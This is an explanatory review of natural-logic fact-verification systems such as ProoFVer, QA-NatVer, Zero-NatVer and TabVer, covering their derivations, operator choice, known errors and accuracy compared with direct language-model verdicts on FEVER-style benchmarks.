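In an example with invented numbers, a claim consists of a name and the phrase "was incapable of writing". One derivation splits the phrase and has the operators equivalence (0.9), independence (0.5) and independence (0.5), whose scores average 0.63. It ends in "not enough information". The model gives that verdict a direct probability of 0.1, so the total is 0.73. The other derivation keeps the phrase whole and has equivalence (0.9) and negation (0.8), which average 0.85. It ends in "refuted", which has a direct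 probability of 0.8, so this derivation wins with a total of 1.65.

Both parts of the design improved accuracy, which fell by 7.7 points without the longer spans and by 3.7 points without the verdict score. But the verdict score can give the model's direct verdict as much weight as all the operators combined, so that verdict partly determines the derivation a reader sees.

Aly and colleagues also tested whether they needed separate questions. They gave ChatGPT definitions and examples of all six operators and had it choose one for each pair. It chose independence more often than QA-NatVer did, and accuracy was 11.9 points lower. (The ChatGPT version also lacked the longer spans, so the questions don't account for the whole difference.)

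### Zero-NatVer: splitting and matching by prompt

Writing even 32 derivations requires annotators who understand natural logic, and a new subject may need new examples. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) describes Zero-NatVer, which uses Llama3-8B, an instruction-tuned model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, without training it further. Strong and colleagues did use 100 claims from Symmetric FEVER to check that their prompts produced answers in the right format.

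The paper's running example is the claim "Oliver Twist, a novel by Dickens, was published before The Pickwick Papers". The evidence dates *The Pickwick Papers* to 1836 and *Oliver Twist* to 1837, so the claim is false.

The first prompt instructs the model to split the claim into parts that someone could check individually. Constrained decoding allows the model only to copy the next token of the claim or start a new line, so it can't add, drop or change a word. Here it produces three spans: "Oliver Twist, a novel by Dickens", "was published before" and "The Pickwick Papers".

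The second prompt contains the claim, the evidence and the list of spans. For each span, the model has to find words in the evidence that support it, refute it or refer to the same thing, and explain the match in a short comment. While the model writes an evidence span, it can't use words that appear only in the claim, so it can't present text copied from the claim as evidence. It can still invent words that appear in neither text, and 12.4% of the spans contained at least one token that wasn't in the evidence. A clean-up step deletes anything that isn't an exact sequence from the evidence.

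A stricter rule would have allowed only words from the evidence. Strong and colleagues tried this and found that it worked badly when a match had to combine distant parts of the evidence. The Dickens claim needs such a match, because "was published before" has to be matched with two publication dates from different sentences.

### From comments to operators

The comments are meant to supply the context missing from QA-NatVer's questions. Someone who sees only "was published before" and two publication dates can't tell which book the claim puts first. The model has this information when it matches the spans, and it writes in its comment on this pair that the evidence refutes the phrase because *Oliver Twist* came out after *The Pickwick Papers*.

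A simple keyword search looks for signs of support or refutation in each comment, and the result limits the choice of operators:

- If the comment indicates support, the candidates are equivalence and forward entailment.
- If it indicates refutation, the candidates are negation, reverse entailment and alternation.
- If it indicates neither, all five operators remain.

The rest of the comment doesn't appear in the derivation. The three pairs for the Dickens claim are as follows.

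| Claim span | Evidence span | Sign in the comment | Operator | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Twist, a novel by Dickens | Oliver Twist … is a novel by Charles Dickens | support | equivalence | supported |
| was published before | The Pickwick Papers, published in 1836 … Oliver Twist, published in 1837 | refutation | negation | refuted |
| The Pickwick Papers | The Pickwick Papers, published in 1836, is a novel … | none | equivalence | refuted |

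Zero-NatVer chooses among the candidates with yes/no questions like those in QA-NatVer, but uses ten for each operator. Strong and colleagues had the language model write the questions. The wording of a question can affect the answer a great deal. With one randomly chosen question per operator, F1 (a measure of accuracy that weighs each verdict equally) had a standard deviation of 3.53 points. Using four questions per operator cut this by more than half.

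The score of operator o for a pair a is a weighted average,

s(o, a) = Σ wᵢ QA(yes | Tᵢ, a),

where Tᵢ is the i-th question, the sum runs over all ten, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The weights come from a single pass over the dataset, which records how confident the model is in its preferred answer to each question. This requires no correct verdicts, but it does require a batch of claims before the system can judge the first one.

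An operator passes if its score is above 0.5, and if none passes, Zero-NatVer chooses independence. Often several pass, and Zero-NatVer then takes the first in a fixed order, regardless of score: equivalence, negation, forward entailment, reverse entailment, alternation. If negation scores 0.55 and alternation scores 0.90, it chooses negation, whereas QA-NatVer would choose the more probable of the two.

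Strong and colleagues chose this order before their experiments and did not tune it. They wanted to avoid operators that wrongly lead to "not enough information", since the automaton can't leave that state. The order only partly prevents this. From "supported", reverse entailment leads to "not enough information" and alternation leads to "refuted", but reverse entailment comes first. So when a comment indicates refutation and both of these operators pass but negation doesn't, the system still ends up in "not enough information".

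The order also favours negation over alternation, and the questions do little to distinguish them. One of the negation questions is whether the two phrases "cannot be true simultaneously", but that is also true of "novel" and "short story", which are a clear case of alternation. Even in the Dickens example, the strictly correct operator for the second pair is alternation, because the claim and the evidence would both be false if the two books had come out on the same day. The verdict is "refuted" either way, because the two operators have different effects only when the automaton is already in "refuted".

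The third pair shows that the verdict can depend on the order. The evidence span contains more than the claim span, including a date and an author, so one could argue for forward entailment. But forward entailment would change "refuted" to "not enough information", which is the wrong verdict. Equivalence avoids this error, and it comes first in the order.

The comments contributed more than any other component. Without them, average accuracy on four English datasets fell by 6.78 points, compared with 2.82 without constrained decoding and 0.45 without the weights. Zero-NatVer uses a single model for every step, which also made it easy to apply to other languages. QA-NatVer needs a separate program to split claims, and Strong and colleagues had one only for English and Danish. They ran Zero-NatVer on claims in Danish, Chinese, Arabic, Russian and Ukrainian.

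However, Zero-NatVer needs more access to the model than some interfaces allow. When Strong and colleagues tried it with ChatGPT, they had to leave out constrained decoding and the weighted average, because OpenAI's interface didn't let them restrict the next token or read the probabilities they needed for the weights.

### Who handles "not" and "every"?

All three systems pass the operators directly to the automaton without computing projection, the step that adjusts the relation between two phrases for words such as "not" and "every" elsewhere in the sentence. The language model therefore has to choose an operator that is already right for the whole sentence, unless the spans are long enough to need no adjustment.

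Longer spans often solve the problem with "not". In both ProoFVer's training data and QA-NatVer, a span without content words joins the next span. "Not" usually doesn't count as a content word, so it tends to stay with the phrase it negates, as in the earlier pairing of "a novel" with "not a short story".

"No" and "every" can change which operator is correct for words further away. Suppose the evidence is "no fish talk" and the claim is "no fish talk loudly". The evidence supports the claim, but a model that compares only "talk" with "talk loudly" should choose reverse entailment, which leads to "not enough information". QA-NatVer can get this right by treating the whole claim as one span, if that derivation has the highest score. Zero-NatVer can get it right if the comment, which the model writes with the full claim available, indicates support. ProoFVer also has the full claim and evidence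 available when it writes each operator, so it could learn to account for "no". But its training rules mostly assigned operators one pair at a time, regardless of the surrounding words, so it had few chances to learn this.

One of ProoFVer's published errors comes from this gap. The claim is that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy", and the evidence describes it as a comedy drama. ProoFVer paired "is neither a drama" with "drama" and "nor comedy" with "comedy", and labelled both pairs as negation. Each label looks reasonable by itself, but the first negation takes the automaton to "refuted" and the second takes it back to "supported", as if the claim contained a double negative.

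Projection would have turned both negations into alternations. For example, changing only one half of the description gives a series that is a comedy but not a drama. This description and the original cannot both be true, but they can both be false. Two alternations lead to "not enough information", which is still wrong, though less misleading than "supported". To reach "refuted", the system would have had to treat "is neither a drama nor comedy" as a single span.

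### Work since 2024

No natural-logic system for fact verification from 2025 or 2026 appears in either of two recent surveys. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 121 works related to formal methods for fact-checking, up to the end of August 2026. The only verifiers in its section on natural logic are ProoFVer, QA-NatVer, an extension to tables, and Zero-NatVer. Its search was not exhaustive, but a broader survey, *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes no newer ones either. Interest has spread to other methods. The organisers of NALOMA, a workshop that began as a way to connect machine learning and natural logic, now also welcome other combinations of machine learning with symbolic methods, though they still describe natural logic with deep learning as "highly promising".

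The most similar later program is *MorphNLI* (Negru, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), which performs natural language inference and was inspired by natural logic. A language model turns the premise into the hypothesis through a series of small edits, making replacements first, then deletions, then insertions. An ordinary inference model compares each sentence with the next and labels the step as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If every step is labelled entailment, the final answer is entailment. Otherwise, the answer is the first label that isn't entailment.

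Negru and colleagues created their training data in much the same way as ProoFVer's. They had GPT-4 generate edits for about 10,000 sentence pairs, using 40 hand-written examples as a guide. They applied several filters, one of which kept only the edits that led to the known answer, and used the 3,027 pairs that passed all the filters to train and validate a smaller model. Some edits went badly wrong when one sentence was in the active voice and the other in the passive. One attempt to edit "Vegetables are being put into a pot by a man" began with "Someone are being put into a pot by a man". The program therefore first rewrites both sentences in the active voice.

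MorphNLI partly solves the projection problem because the inference model compares whole sentences. When it compares "no fish talk" with "no fish talk loudly", its input includes the word "no", so it can label the step as entailment. But Negru and colleagues dropped the seven operators and the automaton, because they found in early experiments that their simpler rule worked better with such flexible edits. The simpler rule can't undo a contradiction, however. In the earlier proof that Spock is not very illogical, the first step changes "logical" to "illogical", which is a contradiction. MorphNLI's rule would stop there and answer "contradiction", while the automaton continues to the second negation and returns to "supported".

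## How accurate are verdicts reached through a derivation?

Reaching a verdict through a derivation can lower accuracy, because one wrong operator can change the verdict. A model that predicts the verdict directly from the claim and the evidence avoids this risk. The size of the loss depends on how much training data a system has and which language model it uses, and some comparisons show no loss.

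### Training on all of FEVER

ProoFVer, which was trained on 145,449 derivations, was about as accurate as the best direct classifier of its time. Krishna and colleagues compared the two on FEVER's hidden test set, using the same program to find evidence for both. ProoFVer got 79.47% of the verdicts right and the classifier, from 2021, got 79.16%, a difference of about 60 claims out of 19,998. Their FEVER scores, which also require the right evidence, were even closer, at 76.82% and 76.78%.

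ProoFVer had a clearer lead with an older search program, scoring 79.25% against 75.96% for CorefBERT, the better of two direct classifiers that used the same program. On the development set, ProoFVer was less accurate on claims that need several evidence sentences (67.45%) than on claims that need only one (81.62%).

### Misleading wording and surplus evidence

The largest gap in ProoFVer's favour is on Symmetric FEVER, where the wording of a claim gives no clue to the verdict. After training on FEVER alone, ProoFVer scored 81.70% and CorefBERT 68.49%. Krishna and colleagues then fine-tuned each system, which means training it a little further, on 708 other examples from Symmetric FEVER. The table shows accuracy before and after. (The FEVER figures are higher than those above because the systems received the annotators' evidence and didn't have to search for it.)

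| System | Symmetric FEVER, before | Symmetric FEVER, after | FEVER, before | FEVER, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoFVer | 81.70% | 85.88% | 89.07% | 86.41% |
| CorefBERT | 68.49% | 85.45% | 88.26% | 78.79% |
| KGAT (the other classifier) | 65.73% | 84.94% | 86.02% | 76.67% |

Fine-tuning nearly closes the gap, probably because it makes the classifiers rely less on phrases like "did not". These phrases no longer predict the verdict in the new examples, so a classifier can only improve by using the evidence. ProoFVer already relied less on them, so it had less to gain.

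But the classifiers lost more than 9 points on FEVER itself, while ProoFVer lost less than 3. Krishna and colleagues attribute the classifiers' loss mainly to Symmetric FEVER having no claims with the third verdict, "not enough information". They think ProoFVer lost less because it learned to write a sequence of words instead of choosing a label. When they added a penalty that limits how far fine-tuning can change a model, CorefBERT recovered to 84.22% on FEVER but lost about half of its gain on Symmetric FEVER.

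A direct classifier can be as robust as a system that uses derivations if it has the right training. Aly and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a language model often used for classification, on two large natural language inference datasets and then on 32 FEVER claims. Its direct verdicts were 83.1% accurate on Symmetric FEVER, while the fully trained ProoFVer scored 82.1% in the same comparison. Kekatos and colleagues had taken the original 13-point gap as a sign that derivations make a system more robust as well as more transparent, and this later result weakens the case for robustness.

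Krishna and colleagues also measured whether verdicts change when the search program returns more evidence than a claim needs. If one sentence already shows that a film came out in 1994, another about its director shouldn't affect the verdict on the date. Their stability error rate is the percentage of claims for which additional evidence changes a verdict of "supported" or "refuted". It was 5.73% for ProoFVer and 9.36% for the 2021 classifier with the same search program. A lower rate is better, but it doesn't mean the verdicts are right, because a system that keeps a wrong verdict also counts as stable.

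ProoFVer had almost no advantage over the previous best system on FEVER 2.0, a set of claims that people wrote to fool fact-verification systems. After fine-tuning on similar claims, it scored 82.79%, compared with 82.51% for the previous best, a difference of about two of the 766 test claims.

### Training on 32 claims

When Aly and colleagues trained ProoFVer on 32 FEVER claims, its accuracy on the development set was 36.2%. With the same number of claims, QA-NatVer reached 64.0% using BART0, a version of BART with extra training on instructions, and 70.3% using Flan-T5, a stronger instruction-tuned model. The Flan-T5 result is 8.2 points below the fully trained ProoFVer.

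The most useful comparison for judging whether the derivation lowers accuracy is with T-Few, a method of training a model to give direct verdicts from a few examples. With the same model (BART0) and the same number of training claims (32), T-Few scored 59.4%, which is 4.6 points below QA-NatVer, so this comparison shows no trade-off between explainability and performance. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* presents QA-NatVer as an example of such a trade-off, but attributes its lower accuracy to the small training set.

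However, the gain may not come from the logic. QA-NatVer learned from hand-written derivations with about five operators per claim, which give much more information than a verdict. It also uses the model's direct verdict to choose between derivations, and without that component its accuracy was 60.3%, about the same as T-Few's. Aly and colleagues give no accuracy for Flan-T5's direct verdicts to compare with the 70.3%, so we can't tell from their results whether the derivation helped or hurt that model.

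QA-NatVer's lead over direct verdicts also shrinks as the training set grows. The table compares QA-NatVer, using BART0, with the DeBERTa classifier already trained on natural language inference.

| FEVER claims used for training | QA-NatVer | DeBERTa, direct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 60.2% | 55.2% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 59.7% |
| 64 | 65.5% | 63.4% |

On Symmetric FEVER, with 32 training claims, QA-NatVer scored 80.9% with BART0 and 85.8% with Flan-T5. The DeBERTa classifier, which gives a verdict without a derivation, scored between the two at 83.1%, so the choice of language model mattered at least as much as whether the system used a derivation.

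### No training examples

Zero-NatVer allows the cleanest comparison, because Strong and colleagues also asked the same model, Llama3-8B, for direct verdicts on the same claims and evidence. Neither method trained the model further on fact verification.

| Dataset | Zero-NatVer | Direct verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER | 51.12% | 58.58% | −7.46 |
| SciFact | 58.33% | 57.00% | +1.33 |
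| PubHealth | 70.01% | 78.18% | −8.17 |
| HoVer | 60.27% | 57.00% | +3.27 |
| Average | 59.93% | 62.69% | −2.76 |

The derivation's losses to the direct verdict are larger than its two wins. For *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) had two people relabel a sample of errors from four datasets, including SciFact and Climate-FEVER. The two agreed only moderately, and the paper treats any difference below about 5 points as within the noise of the labels. By that rule of thumb, Zero-NatVer's win on SciFact is a tie, and its win on HoVer probably is too, while its losses on Climate-FEVER and PubHealth are real.

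Strong and colleagues argue that memorisation may inflate the accuracy of the direct verdicts. Llama3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which probably included some of these datasets, so it may have memorised some of the answers. They expect this to help Zero-NatVer less, because Zero-NatVer never prompts the model for a verdict. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Memorisation could still affect Zero-NatVer, because a model that has memorised that a claim is false could write a comment that indicates refutation, which would then limit the choice of operators.

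Zero-NatVer does well compared with other natural-logic systems. QA-NatVer averaged 50.97% on the four datasets when it used Llama3-8B without training. Strong and colleagues also tested systems trained on FEVER derivations. ProoFVer averaged 52.9% with all of its training data, and QA-NatVer averaged 57.3% with Flan-T5 and 64 examples. ProoFVer got only 43.35% right on Climate-FEVER, so it has the same trouble with real claims as direct classifiers trained on FEVER.

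### Other languages and larger models

Outside English, the results are again mixed. With Llama3-8B, Zero-NatVer was slightly more accurate than the direct verdict in Danish (62.55% against 61.7%) but less accurate in Arabic (57.35% against 63.98%) and on a set of Russian and Ukrainian claims (86.57% against 87.95%). It was much more accurate in Chinese (53.2% against 24.04%), but the direct prompt's score there is so low that the prompt probably failed in some way, which makes this a poor measure of what the derivation adds.

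QA-NatVer can also check Danish claims after training on English ones. With a multilingual model and 32 training claims, it scored 61.0% on Danish claims, compared with 59.2% for T-Few. The fully trained ProoFVer scored 56.9% on the same Danish claims after a program translated them into English.

The choice of language model makes a large difference to Zero-NatVer. Strong and colleagues ran it on SciFact with five models:

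| Model | Accuracy on SciFact |
|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41.67% |
| Llama2-13B | 42.16% |
| Llama2-70B | 60.33% |
| Llama3-8B | 58.33% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 53.00% |

Within the Llama2 family, almost all of the improvement comes between 13 and 70 billion parameters. Llama3-8B, a newer model, nearly matches the largest Llama2 at about a ninth the size. GPT-3.5-Turbo was at a disadvantage because it ran without constrained decoding or weighted questions. Stronger models seem to write better derivations, but they should also give better direct verdicts. Strong and colleagues report direct verdicts only for Llama3-8B, so we can't tell from their results whether the gap between the two methods narrows or widens as models improve.

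### Direct verdicts from current models

All of these models are far weaker than those of 2026. Si and colleagues tested direct verdicts on 12 datasets, where the only choice was whether or not the document supports the claim. Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later version of Zero-NatVer's model, had an average F1 of 56.3. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, averaged 86.1 and scored 82.9 on a cleaned-up version of HoVer. A model didn't need to be large to score this well, since Si and colleagues raised the same small Llama model to 86.4 with 28,000 training examples.

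Newer models can do better still when they have the right evidence. Bao, Wang and colleagues (*SciTrue*, 2026) entered a contest to check scientific claims against tables and figures, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had an F1 of 98.01 on the hidden test set. The contest's design helps to explain this high score. Most claims appeared twice, once with the original table or figure and once with a slightly altered copy, so exactly one of the two was "supported". Bao and colleagues matched up the two versions of each claim and gave that label to whichever had the higher score, which a fact-checker with a single claim couldn't do. In an earlier test with a combination of models, this method raised the share of pairs with both labels right from 72.2% to 93.5%.

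Finding the evidence is a much bigger problem. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced evidence from a search program with evidence chosen by annotators, the accuracy of two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 points, depending on the dataset. In their tests, a frontier model whose weights aren't public did worse with evidence from a search program than with no evidence. A derivation wouldn't solve this, because it would pair the claim with phrases from the same unhelpful pages.

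Results on Climate-FEVER show how much the scores depend on the set-up. In *OpenFC* (2026), a study of systems that search for their own evidence, GPT-5.4 was 48.60% accurate on this dataset without tools and 45.60% accurate with them. Llama3-8B scored 58.58% in Strong and colleagues' test, but the results are not directly comparable, because *OpenFC* includes the "disputed" label and GPT-5.4 identified fewer than 1% of the claims that carry it. The dataset's labels are also unreliable, because its annotators often disagreed.

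Current models may tend to err by being too cautious. *LiveFact* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 1,390 news claims that the supplied evidence explicitly contradicted. The model labelled 83.24% of them fake. The benchmark's error analysis attributes the errors on 16.55% of the claims to caution and those on 0.22% to hallucination. Derivations have a similar weakness, since a single independence operator is enough to produce "not enough information". Using GPT-5.2 to write derivations could therefore make this kind of error more common, unless breaking the claim into smaller parts makes the model less cautious.

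### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published results for ProoFVer, QA-NatVer or Zero-NatVer using a language model released in 2025 or 2026, and the survey by Kekatos and colleagues lists none. It is therefore unknown how accurate a current model's verdicts are when it reaches them through a derivation, or how they compare in accuracy with the verdicts it gives directly.

Two findings suggest that reaching verdicts through a derivation would reduce accuracy only slightly. Choosing an operator is much like natural language inference on short phrases, and *LOGicalThought* (2025) reports that newer models scored 90–95% on existing inference benchmarks in a pilot study with basic prompts. Si and colleagues also tried splitting each claim into simple facts and accepting the claim only if the document supported every one. GPT-5.2's average F1 fell only from 86.1 to 85.9. But this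 method uses no operators, and each fact is a complete statement, which is easier to judge than a fragment like "was published before".

However, the chance of an error grows with each step of a derivation. The hand-written derivations for QA-NatVer have about five operators each. If a model chose each operator correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, only 77% of five-step derivations would be entirely correct. At 99%, 95% would be. The verdicts would be more accurate than this, because some wrong operators don't affect them. But if a model's direct verdicts are already right more than 95% of the time, even a few derivations that reach the wrong verdict could make the method less accurate than asking the model directly.

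A fairly simple experiment would be to run one current model on the same claims and evidence, with and without a derivation. An open-weight model would give Zero-NatVer the model access it lacked with ChatGPT.

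## Which claims fall outside what natural logic can express?

Unless the claim or its evidence is always true or always false, the two stand in one of the seven relations. A system can therefore pair the whole claim with all of the evidence and choose a single operator, but a reader learns no more from that derivation than from a direct verdict. The important limits are on which claims natural logic can break into smaller steps that are easier to check.

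Small edits can't handle De Morgan's laws for quantifiers, for example. To get from "not all birds fly" to "some birds do not fly", Aly and Vlachos pair "not all" with "some … do not" and label the pair an equivalence. As they acknowledge, the derivation doesn't show why the two phrases are equivalent, so readers have to work that out themselves.

### Three wrong verdicts from ProoFVer

Krishna and colleagues published three of ProoFVer's wrong derivations, including the ones discussed earlier about *Psych* and "Hot Right Now", to illustrate well-known limits of natural logic. In each case, the evidence refutes the claim.

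| Claim | Evidence | Operators | ProoFVer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Psych* is neither a drama nor comedy | a comedy drama | equivalence, negation, negation | supported |
| "Hot Right Now" is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh | a single by DJ Fresh | equivalence, forward entailment, equivalence | supported |
| North Vietnam existed from 1934 to 1940 and at no other time | existed from 1945 to 1976 | equivalence, alternation, alternation, then one with no effect | not enough information |

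Only the claim about North Vietnam falls outside what natural logic can express. For the other two, natural logic has operators that give the right verdict, but the model used the wrong ones.

In the *Psych* derivation, the two negations cancel out. Treating the whole phrase as a single span would avoid this, and so would a derivation in smaller steps. "A comedy drama" entails "a drama", and "not a drama" negates that, which takes the automaton to "refuted". Adding "nor comedy" only makes the sentence more specific, so the operator is reverse entailment and the verdict stays "refuted". In ProoFVer's format, this derivation would leave "nor comedy" unpaired with any phrase in the evidence. But the rules used to create its training data label an unpaired phrase as negation if it contains a negation word, so the model may have learned this mistake from that data.

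The correct operator for "mistakenly attributed" is alternation, because a song can't be both by DJ Fresh and mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh, and most songs are neither. ProoFVer assigned forward entailment instead. Krishna and colleagues found that deleting "mistakenly" from the claim didn't change the operators.

Natural logic already covers words similar to "mistakenly", such as "pretended". MacCartney and Manning put "he pretended he was sick" in alternation with "he was sick". However, they had no complete list of adjectives that behave like "former" or "alleged", and the logic alone doesn't determine that "mistakenly" belongs with "pretended". A system needs examples or prior information about the word's meaning to classify it.

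The North Vietnam derivation goes wrong because ProoFVer compared the start and end years separately. The first alternation moves the automaton to "refuted", but the second moves it to "not enough information", a state it can't leave. If only one year had been wrong, the automaton would still have been in "refuted" after both comparisons.

Pairing "from 1934 to 1940" with "from 1945 to 1976" in one step would give a single alternation and the right verdict. But natural logic has no rules for ordering numbers or calculating with them. If the claim were that North Vietnam existed in 1950, the correct operator would be forward entailment, because 1950 falls between 1945 and 1976. The model would have to make that comparison itself, and the derivation would show only the result.

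### TabVer: calculating first, then choosing an operator

Everyday reasoning often mixes logic with counting. Van Benthem and Icard give the example that if all A except one are B, and all B except two are C, then all A except at most three are C. One way to cover such cases is to add counting to the logic, but when they add it to full first-order logic, the system becomes so complex that no program could list all its valid inferences.

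Aly and Vlachos took a simpler approach with TabVer, which checks claims against tables. They kept the automaton and did the arithmetic before choosing the operators. In their main example, the claim is that Ortegal, a district in Spain, had three municipalities and a population larger than 12,000 in 2018. The table lists four municipalities with their populations but gives no total. TabVer goes through four steps:

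1. A language model splits the claim into two subclaims, one about the municipalities and one about the population.
2. A second model writes questions about the important parts of each subclaim. For "larger than 12,000", it asks for Ortegal's total population in 2018.
3. A third model copies the relevant figures from the table and writes out the calculation: 3,945 + 1,126 + 1,363 + 5,804 = 12,238. Constrained decoding limits it to numbers in the table and a fixed set of functions, such as sum, count and average. The answer is "SUM 12,238".
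4. QA-NatVer's method pairs the answers with the claim spans and chooses the operators.

12,238 is in the set of numbers larger than 12,000, so the operator for the population is forward entailment. The answer keeps the function's name because it affects what the number means. "COUNT 5" is a count of five things, and "COMP 5" is a difference of five between two things.

| Claim span | Answer from the table | Operator | Verdict on the subclaim |
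|---|---|---|---|
| had three municipalities | COUNT 4 | alternation | refuted |
| had a population larger than 12,000 | SUM 12,238 | forward entailment | supported |

A fixed rule combines the verdicts. The claim is supported if the evidence supports every subclaim, and refuted if the evidence refutes at least one. Otherwise the verdict is "not enough information". Here, the verdict is "refuted".

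Without the split, the alternation would take the automaton to "refuted" and the forward entailment would then take it to "not enough information". Splitting would also help with the North Vietnam claim, because each wrong year could refute a separate subclaim. In one run on FEVEROUS, TabVer's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 66.3% without splitting. When Aly and Vlachos removed the calculations and the limits on decoding, accuracy fell to 66.1% overall, and from 71.4% to 61.0% on claims that need numerical reasoning.

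TabVer can't assign one claim span a series of operators, such as the two steps from "cat" to "dog" to "poodle". This is a problem for claims where a single phrase depends on several pieces of evidence that simple arithmetic can't combine.

### What a number in a claim means

Even after the calculation, the choice of operator can depend on how people read the number in the claim. TabVer normally treats a plain number as exact, but a number can mean "at least" in the subject of "every", as in the earlier example about bonuses, and it often does after "not". Suppose a footballer scored 60 goals in a season, and the claim is that the player has not scored 50 goals in a season. The claim could be true if "50" means exactly 50, but most people would call it false because they take "50" to mean "at least 50".

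Round numbers also allow some tolerance, which linguists call a pragmatic halo. If Messi scored 101 goals, most readers would accept "a hundred" in a social media post, but the same figure in a scientific article would be an error. The tolerance is usually wider for multiples of five and ten, so people are more likely to accept "100" when the true figure is 101 than "101" when it is 100. Words like "about" make the tolerance explicit, so evidence of 99 goals supports a claim of "about a hundred".

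Natural logic can represent each of these readings. If "a hundred" includes 101, the operator is forward entailment, and if it doesn't, the operator is alternation. But the logic doesn't determine how precise a claim needs to be, and the claim and the evidence may not indicate it either. TabVer learns its readings from hand-written derivations, so its verdicts follow the standard of precision used by the people who wrote them. A reviewer with a different standard could reject a step that the system's designers consider correct.

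### How well TabVer works

Aly and Vlachos tested TabVer on 2,011 FEVEROUS claims whose evidence is entirely in tables. They supplied the correct tables, so the systems didn't have to search for them, and trained on only 64 claims. They compared TabVer mainly with MistralOrca-7B, a language model they trained to give verdicts directly, and with Binder. Binder has a language model translate each claim into SQL, a database query language, and then runs the query on the table.

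| System | All claims | Claims that need numerical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| TabVer | 71.4% | 70.1% |
| MistralOrca-7B, direct verdict | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| Binder | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| QA-NatVer | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Always "refuted" | 61.7% | 64.8% |

TabVer's lead over the direct classifier is modest, and its training data contained more information. Aly and Vlachos wrote out the calculations and derivations for the 64 claims, while the direct classifier learned only from the claims' verdicts. Binder did barely better than always answering "refuted", but it normally uses much larger models than the one in this test. With enough training data, a direct classifier can overtake TabVer. TAPAS, a model designed for tables, scored 73.0% after training on 18,836 claims.

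Without further training, TabVer (65.6%) and Binder (65.1%) were nearly tied on TabFact, a benchmark with neater tables. Binder was more accurate on simple claims (76.9% against 72.6%) and TabVer on complex ones (62.1% against 59.1%).

The derivations have some advantages over SQL queries for a reader. In one example, the claim misspells the company "Asiacom Philippines" as "Asiacom Philippine". Binder's query looks for an exact match, so its verdict is "refuted". A derivation can pair the two spellings and label them equivalent, so a reader can see the assumption and decide whether to accept it. A derivation also has to include every part of the claim, while a query can leave out a part without warning. Binder's query for this claim checked that the company was a major shareholder but not that it held shares in Globe Telecom.

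Aly and Vlachos also tested how the systems respond to small changes in numbers. They took 91 supported claims and altered a number in each in 17 ways. The table shows how often a correct "supported" verdict stayed the same after the change.

| Change | Should the verdict stay "supported"? | TabVer | Binder | Direct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | no | 36.3% | 57.7% | 63.4% |
| Round the number and add a word like "about" | yes | 57.0% | 56.4% | 40.6% |
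| Add a correct "at most" or "at least" | yes | 49.1% | 78.8% | 37.8% |
| Add an incorrect "at most" or "at least" | no | 31.8% | 53.8% | 32.9% |

When the number was off by 1, TabVer kept its verdict much less often than the other two systems. This is the right behaviour for FEVEROUS, whose annotators had to mark a claim as refuted if a plain number didn't match exactly. Of the three systems, only TabVer accepted approximations like "about 100" clearly more often than numbers that were off by 1.

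But some of this apparent precision may just be a tendency to change the verdict whenever the number changes. TabVer wrongly dropped about half of its "supported" verdicts when a correct "at most" or "at least" was added to the claim. Binder was better at telling correct limits from incorrect ones, with a gap of 25 points between the two rows, compared with 17 for TabVer.

TabVer is also weak at choosing the right calculation. On a sample of 160 claims, it chose the right function 76.0% of the time, about the same as Binder's 76.5%. Most of these claims needed no calculation beyond copying a figure. When a claim required counting, TabVer chose a counting function only 46.4% of the time, compared with 85.7% for Binder.

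TabVer used language models with at most 7 billion parameters, but numerical claims have also been difficult for newer models. Chungkham (2025) found in *Think Right, Not More* that even models trained to reason step by step struggled with real claims that combine several conditions with numbers. Generating several lines of reasoning and training another model to choose among them improved performance by 18.8% over a single attempt. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes a fact-checking competition, reports that claims with numbers were still harder for language models than other claims in early 2026.

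### True claims that mislead

Better arithmetic doesn't help with claims that follow from the evidence but give readers a false impression. In *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue that fact-checkers based on formal logic, including ProoFVer and Zero-NatVer, can't detect misleading claims, which they define as factually correct claims that imply something false or unsupported.

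Suppose the only evidence is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. A logic-based system would approve the claim that tariffs for "either France or some other European countries" will go up 10%, because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. But people who read this claim usually conclude that tariffs for other countries might go up too, and the evidence gives no reason to think so.

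Chan and colleagues give five examples like this one, all from the rules of first-order and modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity). They didn't run any fact-checking system on the examples, so the problem may not carry over to natural logic. The table applies the operators to each claim, using the same evidence about France.

| Claim | What readers infer | Verdict if the operators are correct |
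|---|---|---|
| Tariffs for France or some other European countries will go up | Tariffs for other countries might go up | supported |
| Tariffs for France will go up, and tariffs for France will go up | There will be two increases | supported |
| It is possible that tariffs for France will go up | They might not go up | supported |
| If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up | If rates do decrease, tariffs will not go up | no standard rule |
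| If tariffs for France do not go up, French goods will flood the market | If tariffs do go up, French goods will not flood the market | no standard rule |

The claim with "or" needs one forward entailment, because "France or some other European countries" includes France. The repeated claim needs only equivalences, since both halves match the evidence. In the claim about possibility, adding "it is possible that" is also a forward entailment. MacCartney and Manning cover a similar case, where "lived" entails "was permitted to live" but not the other way round.

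The two claims with "if" are different. In first-order logic, "if B, then A" is true whenever A is true or B is false, even if A and B are unrelated. MacCartney and Manning's system has no such rule because they leave words that connect whole statements to future work. The added "if" phrase therefore defaults to reverse entailment, and the verdict is "not enough information". A model could still reach "supported" by comparing the whole claim with the evidence in one step, but it would have to interpret "if" as first-order logic defines it.

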